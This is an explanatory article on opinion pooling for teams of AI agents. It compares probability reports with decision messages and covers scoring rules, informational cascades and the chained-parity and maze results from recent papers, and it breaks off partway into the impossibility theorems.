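# What pooling theory says about AI agents sharing soft beliefs instead of decisions

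## What does it mean for AI agents to share beliefs, and how are beliefs combined?

Opinion pooling is the problem of turning several probabilities for the same event into one. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, while the governor of Florida wants a single number. People who build teams of AI agents now have the same problem. An AI agent here is a language model working through a task, often over several steps. Several agents might review the same code change, and an overseer (a person or another program) then has to decide whether to act on their reports.

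The agents in such a team often know different things. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that each inspect different files because the codebase is too large for one model to read at once. The same limit often prevents the agents from sending each other everything they have read, and a model that did receive it all might still fail to use it. So the agents send short messages, and the builder has to choose what goes into them.

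### Decisions, beliefs, ensembles and debates

A decision gives one answer, such as "the change is safe". A probability report, or soft belief, gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 80% safe and 20% unsafe. An overseer can always turn a probability report into a decision by taking the most probable answer, but can't recover the probabilities from the decision. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, point out that a majority vote therefore counts an agent that assigns 0.6 to an option the same as one that assigns it 0.99.

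Teams also differ in whether the agents see each other's messages. In an ensemble, the agents answer separately and a rule combines their answers. In a debate, they read each other's answers or arguments and revise their own over one or more rounds. Wang and colleagues built a debate system in which the agents report probabilities. Three models from different developers answer multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In each round after the first, every agent receives a summary of the others' latest reasoning and probabilities, then gives a new probability distribution over the options. The system averages the three distributions and uses the result to decide whether to act on its own or hand the question to a human.

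A debate still needs a pooling rule to combine the agents' answers at the end, and that rule may matter more than the discussion. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites recent work in which the gains from debate were unstable and often came from combining the answers rather than from the exchange. It also describes methods that show each agent's confidence to the other agents, or to an aggregator that weights claims by it, and others that use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), every message includes an answer and a confidence, and the method trains the agents to report calibrated confidence and to use the confidence other agents report.

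Pooling theory is much older than language models. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace its simplest rule, a weighted average, to Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace". Papers on AI agents still cite Genest and Zidek (1986), *Combining Probability Distributions*, a critical review with an annotated bibliography. The early work was about panels of human experts, but its formulas apply to anything that outputs a probability.

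Builders of AI agents have adopted pooling theory partly because they were already pooling without calling it that. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), for example, classes voting in an ensemble of language models as a form of linear pooling. The theory also provides a benchmark. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) calculates the best prediction possible from the agents' probability reports and compares it with the best prediction possible from all the underlying evidence. The difference is due to information missing from the reports. If a team does worse than the reports allow, the additional loss comes from the models that produced or used them.

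### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A human forecaster who says "80%" has given one number, but at least three numbers could count as a language model's probability for an answer, and they can differ for the same answer.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The builder can read these probabilities and use the probability of the tokens that spell "safe" as the model's confidence in that answer. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean over the tokens so that length alone doesn't lower the score. Strictly, this is the probability that one piece of text follows another, and it changes when the preceding text changes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets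 and changed only the text before them. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that, in models that take both images and text, written reasoning almost determines the final answer before the model gives it. The answer's token probability then mostly reflects whether it fits the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. Many commercial models also don't expose token probabilities at all.

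The builder can also ask the model to state a number. This takes little compute, works with any model, and suits a debate because the number is already text. But the number depends on how one asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small open models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They then offered the models a bet on the same questions: gain one point for a right answer, lose two for a wrong one, or pass. A model that is more than two-thirds sure should answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

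The remaining method is to run the model repeatedly with some randomness and count how often it gives each answer. If eight runs out of ten end in "safe", the report is 0.8. Shi and colleagues use ten runs per message, which takes about ten times as much computation as asking once. The count measures how consistent the model is with itself, so a mistake it repeats every time scores as high as a correct answer it repeats every time. In a small test on 100 trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that the repeated samples all agreed on the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

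The evidence conflicts on which method of obtaining a confidence number is best. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement across samples did, while Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse. The studies differ in the models, the questions and the number of samples (three extra answers versus ten), and any of these differences might explain the conflict. When a message contains only "0.8", it is safest to assume the number means little until the reader knows how it was obtained and how reliable such numbers have been in the past.

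### What makes a probability report good

An agent is calibrated if, among all the cases where it reports a probability of 0.7, it is right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its reports are closer to 0 or 1 than its record warrants, for example if it is right in only 80% of the cases where it reports 0.95. Both are properties of a long series of reports, so a single wrong answer at 0.95 shows very little.

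Calibration alone is also fairly easy to achieve. If 28% of a model's answers are right, a forecaster who says "28%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is how far reports move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Sharpness is useful only if the reports stay calibrated, since anyone can produce extreme numbers.

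Ghosh and colleagues found almost exactly this case on 842 questions where about 28% of the answers were right. Stated confidence (five verbal labels, converted to probabilities and recalibrated) had a calibration error of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement across samples, largely because it stayed near the base rate. Agreement across samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it had a better Brier score, which reflects both calibration and this ability to separate answers.

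The Brier score is one of the proper scoring rules. A scoring rule takes a reported probability and the actual outcome and returns a score, and Neyman and Roughgarden define a proper one as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. For a yes/no question with reported probability $p$, and $y$ equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the two standard rules are:

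$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2 \quad \text{(lower is better)}$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = \ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome}) \quad \text{(higher is better)}$$

Suppose an agent believes that a change is 70% likely to be safe. If it reports 0.7, its Brier score is 0.09 when the change is safe and 0.49 when it isn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81, and the expected score worsens to 0.25. The expected logarithmic score also worsens, from −0.61 to −0.76. Some other scores reward overconfidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, the same agent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty that the change is safe.

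The Brier and logarithmic scores, both proper scoring rules, differ most for probabilities near 0 and 1. An agent that gave probability 0.01 to what happened gets a Brier score of 0.980, barely better than the 0.998 it would get for giving 0.001. The logarithmic scores are much further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9. An overseer who cares about the difference between a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-thousand risk therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

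One more scale is necessary before the pooling rules make sense. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.8 has 1.39, 0.95 has 2.94 and 0.99 has 4.60. On this scale, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is bigger than the step from 0.5 to 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a test is four times as likely to pass on a safe change as on an unsafe one, a pass moves even odds of safety to 4 to 1. A pass on a second test of the same strength moves them to 16 to 1, provided the two results are independent once we know whether the change is safe. Log-odds are useful because multiplying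 odds is the same as adding log-odds, so independent pieces of evidence add up.

### Three pooling rules

Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to answer $y$, and let the weights $w_i$ be non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A larger weight means more trust in that agent. The linear pool is the weighted average:

$$p(y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y)$$

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes this as the prevalent way to merge probabilistic forecasts, and Wang and colleagues use it with equal weights. The logarithmic pool, which some authors call geometric, multiplies where the linear pool adds:

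$$p(y) = c \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

The constant $c$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a yes/no question this amounts to averaging the agents' log-odds. The multiplicative pool drops the weights and takes the plain product:

$$p(y) = c \prod_i p_i(y)$$

For a yes/no question that means adding the log-odds without dividing by the number of agents.

In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of three epidemiologists who assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to polio being gone by 2030. With equal weights, the linear pool is their average, 0.5. If the third expert doesn't research polio and gets a weight of one-fifth, against two-fifths for each of the others, the linear pool drops to 0.46. The logarithmic pool with equal weights uses geometric means, which are about 0.438 for "gone" and 0.458 for "not gone". These add up to less than 1, so each is divided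 by their sum, giving 0.49 for "gone". The multiplicative pool uses the products instead, which are 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084 for "gone" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096 for "not gone". Dividing 0.084 by the sum of the two products gives 0.47.

Those answers are close because the experts disagree and their evidence roughly cancels. The rules' answers differ more when all the experts lean the same way, because the average of similar numbers stays about the same as more experts join, while the sum keeps growing.

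If all the agents started from the same prior probability, the plain product counts that prior once per agent, because each report already contains it. The product therefore needs correcting unless the prior odds are even. Dietrich and List allow an extra factor in the product, and Chu and Shen use a corrected version that removes the surplus copies of the prior.

### The running example

Three agents review a code change. Before any of them looked, the odds that it was safe were even. Each now reports a probability of 0.8 that it is safe, and the overseer will approve the change only if the combined probability is above 0.95. With equal weights, the rules give:

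| Rule | Calculation | Result | Above 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 for, 0 against | "Safe" | No probability to compare |
| Linear pool | (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.80 | No |
| Logarithmic pool | Odds of (4 × 4 × 4)^(1/3) = 4 to 1 | 0.80 | No |
| Multiplicative pool | Odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 0.985 | Yes |

Under either average, the overseer holds the change back, however many more agents report 0.8. Under the multiplicative pool, the overseer approves it, but only because there is a third report. Two reports would have produced odds of 16 to 1, or 0.94, which is too low. An overseer who accepts any unanimous vote would also approve the change, without learning that every agent saw a one-in-five chance of trouble. The three reports look the same whether the agents ran separate tests or all read the results of one test, so the overseer can't tell from the numbers alone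 which pool is right.

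## What does a probability tell other agents that a decision does not, and what does it leave out?

A decision doesn't show how close the call was. When agents work one after another and each reads what the earlier ones decided, the group can stop learning after its first few messages. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this for people who choose in sequence. It defines an informational cascade as a situation in which someone who has seen others' choices does best by copying them, regardless of their own information. The group can settle on the wrong answer even though everyone in the model reasons correctly and wants only the right one.

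### How correct reasoning leads agents to ignore their own evidence

In a simple example, AI agents review a code change in turn. Before any tests, the change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right result 80% of the time, and then announces "safe" or "unsafe". Later agents see the announcements but not the test results. If an agent's evidence is evenly balanced, it flips a coin.

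The first agent's test passes, so it announces "safe". Everyone can infer that the test passed, which is worth odds of 4 to 1. If the second agent's test also passes, it announces "safe" too. If its test fails, the two results cancel and it flips the coin. A second "safe" is therefore weaker evidence than the first. The second agent would announce it 90% of the time if the change were safe and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the announcement multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

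So the third agent starts from odds of 6 to 1 in favour of "safe". A failed test of its own divides these odds by 4, leaving 1.5 to 1, which still favours "safe". It therefore announces "safe" whatever its test shows. The fourth agent learns nothing from that announcement and faces the same choice, as does every later agent.

If an overseer hears a hundred agents in this line announce "safe", the odds that they are right are 6 to 1, or 86%. Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives the same 86% chance of ending in a correct cascade when tests are 80% accurate, and a 63% chance when they are 60% accurate. One agent working alone would be right 80% and 60% of the time. If the agents had passed on their test results, the group would have become almost certain of the right answer as the line grew. Cascades also start early. Even when tests are barely better than a coin flip, a line of ten agents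 has less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding one.

Because a cascade is based on so little evidence, one more public test result can be enough to make agents use their own tests again. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of later work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that if the first agent's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second agent already defers. The whole group then acts on a single piece of evidence. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which reduces this problem. A builder who lets a slightly stronger model speak first and shows the others its decision risks creating the same problem.

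### How fine does the message have to be?

Now let the agents report probabilities, and let each one see only the report just before its own. Suppose the first two tests pass by bad luck and the next four fail:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Message if agents share decisions | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
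| Message if agents share probabilities | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Agent 3 reports 0.80 after a failed test and would have reported 0.98 after a pass, so agent 4 receives its evidence either way. Agent 4 doesn't need the individual results, because the 0.80 reflects all the tests so far.

Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, analysed when a sequence of choices settles on the right one. As the review by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains, Lee showed that wrong cascades always remain possible if agents must pick from a discrete set of options. No cascade occurs if the options form a continuum and the best choice shifts a little whenever the agent's evidence does, because every choice then reflects some of the agent's own evidence.

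Real messages have limited precision, and adding a few more levels doesn't always help. The review describes a case where agents can report only 0, ½ or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, as under the Brier score. An agent with a 70% accurate test then does best by reporting ½ whatever the result, because the average penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the test. The first report therefore carries no information, and neither does any later one. Five levels avoid this and cut the group's eventual error by more than half. With tests that are 51% accurate, though, 49 levels work no better than three, because ½ is still the closest option to what the first agent believes.

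Ghosh and colleagues found that the probabilities language models state tend to cluster near the top of the scale. An agent that could send any number from 0 to 100 but nearly always sends 90 or 95 is in effect using a scale with very few levels.

A continuous scale doesn't always prevent cascades either. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, give a counter-example in which agents may name any point on a circle and try to land close to a hidden target. Each agent's private clue points to one of two arcs that make up the circle. The best guess is always the midpoint of one of the arcs, so the agents only ever name two points, and a cascade eventually starts. With three arcs and three possible clues, no cascade would start. A message prevents cascades if it changes whenever the sender's belief changes. An agent sends such a message when a proper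 scoring rule gives it its best score for reporting its exact belief.

If agents occasionally receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of other agents' decisions, a group that shares only decisions still reaches the right answer eventually, although according to the review this can take a very long time. Code reviewers sometimes have such evidence, for example an input that reliably crashes the program. The cascade argument therefore applies most clearly to code reviews in which every agent has only weak evidence.

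### Do language models follow the crowd?

The theory assumes that agents weigh evidence correctly, which language models don't quite do. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) adapted the standard laboratory test of cascades for nine models. In each trial, a model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, and the prompt described the clue and each adviser as equally accurate. A correct reasoner would give each a weight of 1. When the stated accuracy was 55%, the models gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. When it was 67% or 70%, they gave both too little weight.

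These weights had little practical effect. In the 55% scenario, the models stated an average confidence of 68%, when the correct figure was 65%. But that scenario described the advisers as deciding without seeing each other's decisions. In a real line of agents, a later decision deserves less weight than a fresh piece of evidence (a factor of 1.5 instead of 4 in the code review), so the same weighting would cause larger errors.

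In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied how such influence builds up over hundreds of agents. They gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Agents came one at a time, picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended the songs they liked. In some runs, they saw how many recommendations each song already had. For all 13 models, seeing these counts shifted the recommendations away from those the same model made without them. When the list also ranked the songs by count, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for every model.

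Hashemi and colleagues also found that the models' choices diverged four to nine times as far as people's had in the music-download experiment that their study copied. That comparison is loose, since the people listened to real music and downloaded it. Models that reason before answering herded less on average, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The models' task had no correct answer, so following the crowd wasn't an error in itself. The study shows that counts of earlier decisions can steer a large group of models, but no agent reported a probability, so it doesn't show whether such reports would have prevented the herding.

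### The chained-parity task

Shi and colleagues prove that probabilities can beat decisions even when only two agents talk, and talk for as long as they like. Their agents, Alice and Bob, have to answer a yes/no question. There are $K$ hidden bits $b_1, \ldots, b_K$, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. The answer depends on the running products of the bits, called prefix parities:

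$$S_j = b_1 b_2 \cdots b_j$$

Given all the bits, the probability that the answer is yes is

$$p^* = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j S_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to less than ½. Every term after the first mixes Alice's bits with Bob's, so neither can calculate $p^*$ alone. The task is a simplified model of multi-step reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the previous step and one new fact.

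In an example with three bits, the weights are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The prefix parities are then +1, −1 and −1, and $p^*$ is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so "no" is the better answer. Alice speaks first. She knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, but the second and third terms both depend on Bob's bit and average out to zero for her, so she reports 0.70.

Bob knows that Alice would have reported 0.30 if her first bit had been −1, so he infers that it was +1. He combines it with his own bit to get the second parity, −1, and reports 0.55. Alice sees the report fall by 0.15, works out the second parity, multiplies it by her third bit and reports 0.45.

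If they exchange decisions, Alice first sends "yes". Bob infers her first bit as before and again arrives at 0.55, so he also sends "yes". If his bit had been +1, he would have arrived at 0.85 and still sent "yes". Alice therefore learns nothing about his bit, and her probability stays the same.

| Round | Speaker | Probability message | Decision message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | Yes |
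| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | Yes |

The first theorem generalises the middle column. If different sequences of parities always lead to different partial sums, each probability message identifies all the parities so far. The next speaker can then add exactly one more:

$$p_k = p_{k-1} + \alpha_k S_k$$

After $K$ rounds, the report equals $p^*$. Before that, its expected squared error exceeds the minimum achievable by the sum of the squared weights still missing. In the example, the excess is 0.0325 after Alice's first message, 0.01 after Bob's, and zero after the third message.

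The second theorem covers decision messages. After Bob hears Alice's first decision, his belief is $\tfrac12 + b_1(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 b_2)$. If $\alpha_1$ is larger than $\alpha_2$, the sum in brackets is positive for either value of his bit, so his decision always follows $b_1$. His decision therefore doesn't reveal his bit to Alice, so her decisions also follow $b_1$, and every message repeats the first. This is a cascade in the sense of Bikhchandani and colleagues, starting with the second message, because Bob's decision no longer depends on his private bit.

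With these three weights, the decision channel fails to produce the best answer whenever the second bit is −1 and the third is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. In those cases the true probability is 0.45 or 0.55, so the best answer is only slightly more likely to be right. Over all cases, Alice and Bob are right 70% of the time with decisions and 72.5% with probabilities. The theorem proves that more rounds can't fix the decision channel, but the loss in accuracy depends on how informative the lost evidence was.

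The task also suits probabilities unusually well, because one number can encode the whole conversation. To decode it, the receiver has to know the weights and read the number precisely. Shi and colleagues suggest, for example, weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which meet the theorem's condition. With those weights, the fifth bit changes the report by only 1.6 percentage points, and an agent that rounds to the nearest 5% would lose it. Shi and colleagues also trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) on the task, and they learned to use such messages. Over five rounds, the transformers matched the theoretical optimum with probability messages and stopped improving with decision messages, as predicted.

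### Overconfident reports and sycophantic reports

The first theorem needs exact probabilities. To see what happens otherwise, Shi and colleagues model a speaker with two faults: it misstates how confident it is, and it drifts towards whatever the previous speaker reported. They call the second fault sycophancy, a word that researchers more often use for a model's tendency to agree with its user. If the correct belief is $p_k$ and the previous report was $p_{k-1}$, the speaker sends

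$$\hat p_k = \tfrac12 + c\,(p_k - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - \tfrac12)$$

A value of $c$ above 1 means overconfidence and a value below 1 underconfidence. A positive $\lambda$ means that the speaker echoes its partner.

Suppose Bob, in the example above, is a little underconfident ($c$ = 0.8) and very sycophantic ($\lambda$ = 1). He should report 0.55 but reports 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.74. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.74 is closer to 0.85, so she concludes that Bob's evidence supports hers when it points the other way. She adds her third bit on that basis and arrives at 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.45.

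Overconfidence alone ($\lambda = 0$) is easier to correct, because anyone with enough past cases can learn what each of Bob's numbers has meant in practice and translate it back. With sycophancy, the same number from Bob can mean different things depending on what Alice reported first, so the translation needs both reports. Shi and colleagues prove that, in this model, a correction trained on both reports with a proper scoring rule recovers the exact belief for any $c$ and $\lambda$, if it has unlimited data and is flexible enough.

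The corrected reports then satisfy a condition called conversation calibration, which comes from the theory of how agents reach agreement by exchanging beliefs. The first report must be calibrated. Every later report must stay calibrated when one also sorts the cases by the report just before it:

$$\Pr(\text{answer is } a \mid \hat p_k, \hat p_{k-1}) = \hat p_k(a)$$

Suppose Bob reports 0.8 for "yes" in 100 cases and "yes" is right in 80 of them, so he is calibrated in the ordinary sense. In 50 of these cases Alice had just reported 0.7, and "yes" was right in 48 (96%). In the other 50 she had reported 0.3, and "yes" was right in 32 (64%). The conversation is therefore not calibrated, and Alice, who knows what she reported, would be wrong to take Bob's 0.8 at face value.

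### The maze experiments

Shi and colleagues tested this on a less artificial task, a maze that two agents have to solve together. The maze is a six-by-six grid, and each agent's map hides a different half of the cells. The agents exchange messages over four rounds before each move, and they fail the maze if they make one wrong move.

Small transformers trained for the task behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Their success rose from round to round when they exchanged probabilities but stayed flat when they exchanged decisions. When Shi and colleagues distorted the probabilities with the formula above, success collapsed. A correction trained on both the current and the previous report restored nearly all of it.

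Shi and colleagues then tested four language models on 30 mazes, with ten runs each: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. When the models shared stated probabilities instead of decisions, success stayed about the same or fell for three of them and rose only slightly for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers next trained a small network on 100 other mazes to recalibrate the stated probabilities before the partner saw them. With the recalibrated numbers, all four models succeeded at least twice as often after four rounds as they had with the raw ones.

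Shi and colleagues ran a check that weakens the evidence that calibrated uncertainty doubles success. Every maze starts in the top left corner and ends in the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. They tried a crude correction that replaced a model's report with 50% down and 50% right whenever its most probable move was up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this did about as well as the trained recalibration, so much of that model's gain came from the layout of these mazes, which has little to do with sharing uncertainty. For GPT-5, the trained recalibration was slightly better after several rounds. The decision messages didn't get the same correction, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the doubling a team that exchanges decisions could also have achieved.

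Shi and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities from ten repeated runs, which worked for one of two models. GPT-4.1-mini did about as well with these estimates as with recalibrated probabilities. GPT-5.4-nano did no better with them than with the probabilities it stated, probably because the estimates were more overconfident than the stated probabilities except when all ten runs agreed. This fits the idea that calibration determines whether a probability message is useful, although two models are weak evidence for it.

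Most surprisingly, success fell close to zero for both models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, when the agents sent each other everything they had written. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of these mazes alone when it sees the whole map, so it can reason about a maze well enough. Apparently, either it couldn't rebuild the map from its partner's text or the partner didn't send what it needed. The prompt also told the models that their moves were timed and to hurry, and they had at most 2,048 tokens for reasoning. More time might well have improved all of these figures.

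### When correct probabilities contain nothing useful

In the chained-parity task, the first bit is informative by itself. If its weight were zero, Alice would have no reason to favor either answer before knowing Bob's bit, so she would report 0.5 whatever she saw. Bob would learn nothing from her report and would also report 0.5, and further rounds would not change either report. The first theorem excludes this case by requiring positive weights and distinct partial sums.

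Chu and Shen give an everyday example. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The types are independent and equally likely. When asked whether the customer got the right connector, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance, whichever type it has seen. No pooling rule can extract the answer from two reports that are always 0.5, and better calibration can't help because both reports are already perfectly calibrated. If the agents instead tell each other which type they saw, they can determine the answer with certainty.

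Code review has the same structure when a fault lies in how two files interact. Suppose one agent reads a function that expects a time in seconds, and another reads the calling code, which passes milliseconds. Neither file is wrong by itself, so both agents might reasonably report that the change is probably safe. Multiplying their reports would make the overseer more confident that the change is safe, even though it will fail.

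Chu and Shen measure how much probability reports leave out with what they call the reporting loss:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $S$ is what all agents know, $U$ is everything they know privately, and $P^*$ is the set of probabilities they would report if each reasoned perfectly. $H$ is the conditional entropy, which equals the lowest expected logarithmic penalty (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed) achievable with the information after the bar. The reporting loss is therefore the extra penalty that no pooling rule can remove. For the connectors, the best forecast from the reports is 50%, with a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.693. The best forecast from the connector types has zero penalty, so the reporting loss is about 0.693, the maximum for a yes/no question.

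The loss is zero when the agents' private evidence is conditionally independent. The same condition justifies multiplying their probabilities and correcting for what they share. Chu and Shen checked this with three agents that each read a 70% reliable sensor on the same machine. For two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, the corrected product of the agents' probabilities was right for all 32 patterns of readings.

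For the harder case, they extended the connector example so that the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. They tested 60 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44, and passing the specifications to a model gave it in all 60. The counts were the same for both Qwen models and a small Gemma model. Both Qwen models reported the exact probabilities that their evidence implied, so poor estimates don't explain their 16 errors.

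The 44 correct answers are also less impressive than they look. Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so an agent that always answered "no match" without reading anything would have done about as well. The overseer did learn something from the reports about how likely a match was, since the pooled probabilities had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.48, against about 0.59 for quoting the base rate every time. But the reports hardly improved the final decision.

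A further test varied the reporting loss across nine settings. Two agents each had a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code, and the two bits gave an extra clue only when combined. Chu and Shen compared the calculated loss with how much worse a team did when it pooled probabilities instead of sharing facts. For the larger Qwen model, the two figures never differed by more than 0.020. In one setting, the calculated loss was 0.275 and the measured loss was 0.290. The gap was much larger for the smaller model, because it made mistakes both in its reports and when it had all the facts. The measure can therefore predict what a competent team will lose, but to calculate it the builder needs to know how the evidence fits together, which nobody knows in most real tasks.

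### Sending facts has its own problems

Facts solve the connector problem only if the agents send the right ones and the recipient can use them. When Chu and Shen let the agents discuss the orders in turn within a limit of 64 tokens, the larger Qwen model got 53 of 60 right instead of all 60. Before each of the seven errors, the first speaker left out at least one of its three relevant facts. It had room to send all three, but the instructions advised it to send at most two.

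Sometimes an agent can't know which facts matter until someone asks. In another task, one agent held an error code and the other held a manual with a yes/no entry for each of 16 or 64 codes. Every probability report was again 0.5. When the agent with the manual sent as many entries as fitted into 64 tokens, the team answered 74 of 100 questions. When the other agent sent the code first, both Qwen models answered all 100. Gemma often failed to send the code, and asking first then didn't help. Writing the entries more compactly also removed the advantage of asking, because the whole manual then fitted into the message.

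But compact messages can be hard to read. With 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model got three of 25 questions wrong even though it had the complete manual and the code. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason. Difficulty reading messages may also explain part of why full responses failed in the mazes while facts worked perfectly in the product orders. The order agents' messages contained a few labelled values, while the maze agents had to find the useful details in a page of their partner's reasoning.

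Probabilities are also not always shorter to send than the raw data. In the sensor task, sending the three raw readings took 24 tokens and the probability reports took about 34, for the same accuracy.

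## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

After the agents report their probabilities, a pooling rule combines them into one report. Since the 1960s, statisticians and philosophers have compared pooling rules by listing properties a sensible rule should have, then proving which rules have them. Some of these properties conflict. The main conflict arises when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as "no fault", "a fault in the login code" and "a fault in the payment code", but not for a single yes/no question, such as whether a code change is safe.

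### What a sensible rule should do

An event is any set of outcomes, so "there is a fault" is the set of the last two outcomes in that list. Let $P_i(E)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to event $E$, and let $P(E)$ be the pooled probability.

Unanimity means that if every agent gives an event the same probability, the pool does too:

$$P_1(E) = \cdots = P_n(E) = x \;\Rightarrow\; P(E) = x$$

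A weaker version covers only cases where the agents agree about every event.

Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the reports about that event. For each event there is some function $G_E$ such that

$$P(E) = G_E(P_1(E), \ldots, P_n(E))$$

Disagreement among the agents about where the fault is then can't change the pooled probability of a fault. The overseer can also merge the two kinds of fault into one outcome before or after pooling and get the same result.

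External Bayesianity is about new evidence that everyone sees and interprets in the same way. Let $L(y)$ be the probability of the evidence if outcome $y$ is true, and let $P^L$ be what $P$ becomes after an update on that evidence by Bayes' rule. If $F$ is the pooling rule, then pooling and updating must give the same answer in either order:

$$F(P_1^L, \ldots, P_n^L) = F(P_1, \ldots, P_n)^L$$

The name comes from *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 RAND memo by Albert Madansky. It proposed that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single person who follows Bayes' rule.

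Preservation of agreed independence means that if every agent considers two events $A$ and $B$ unrelated, the pool does too:

$$P_i(A \cap B) = P_i(A)\,P_i(B) \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B)$$

Despite the similar names, this has nothing to do with eventwise independence, which restricts the formula and not the events.

Always copying one agent's report meets all of these requirements. Theorists call this a dictatorship and add a requirement that excludes it.

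### How each pool fails

The linear pool fails external Bayesianity, because averaging reports before an update can give a different result from averaging them after it. Suppose two agents report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that a change is safe. The change then passes a test that safe changes are four times as likely to pass as unsafe ones. If the overseer had already averaged the reports to 0.5, the pass raises the average to 0.80. If the agents update first, their reports become 0.94 and 0.50, which average 0.72. An overseer who approves changes above 0.75 would approve this one if the test result arrived after the averaging, but hold it back if the result arrived before.

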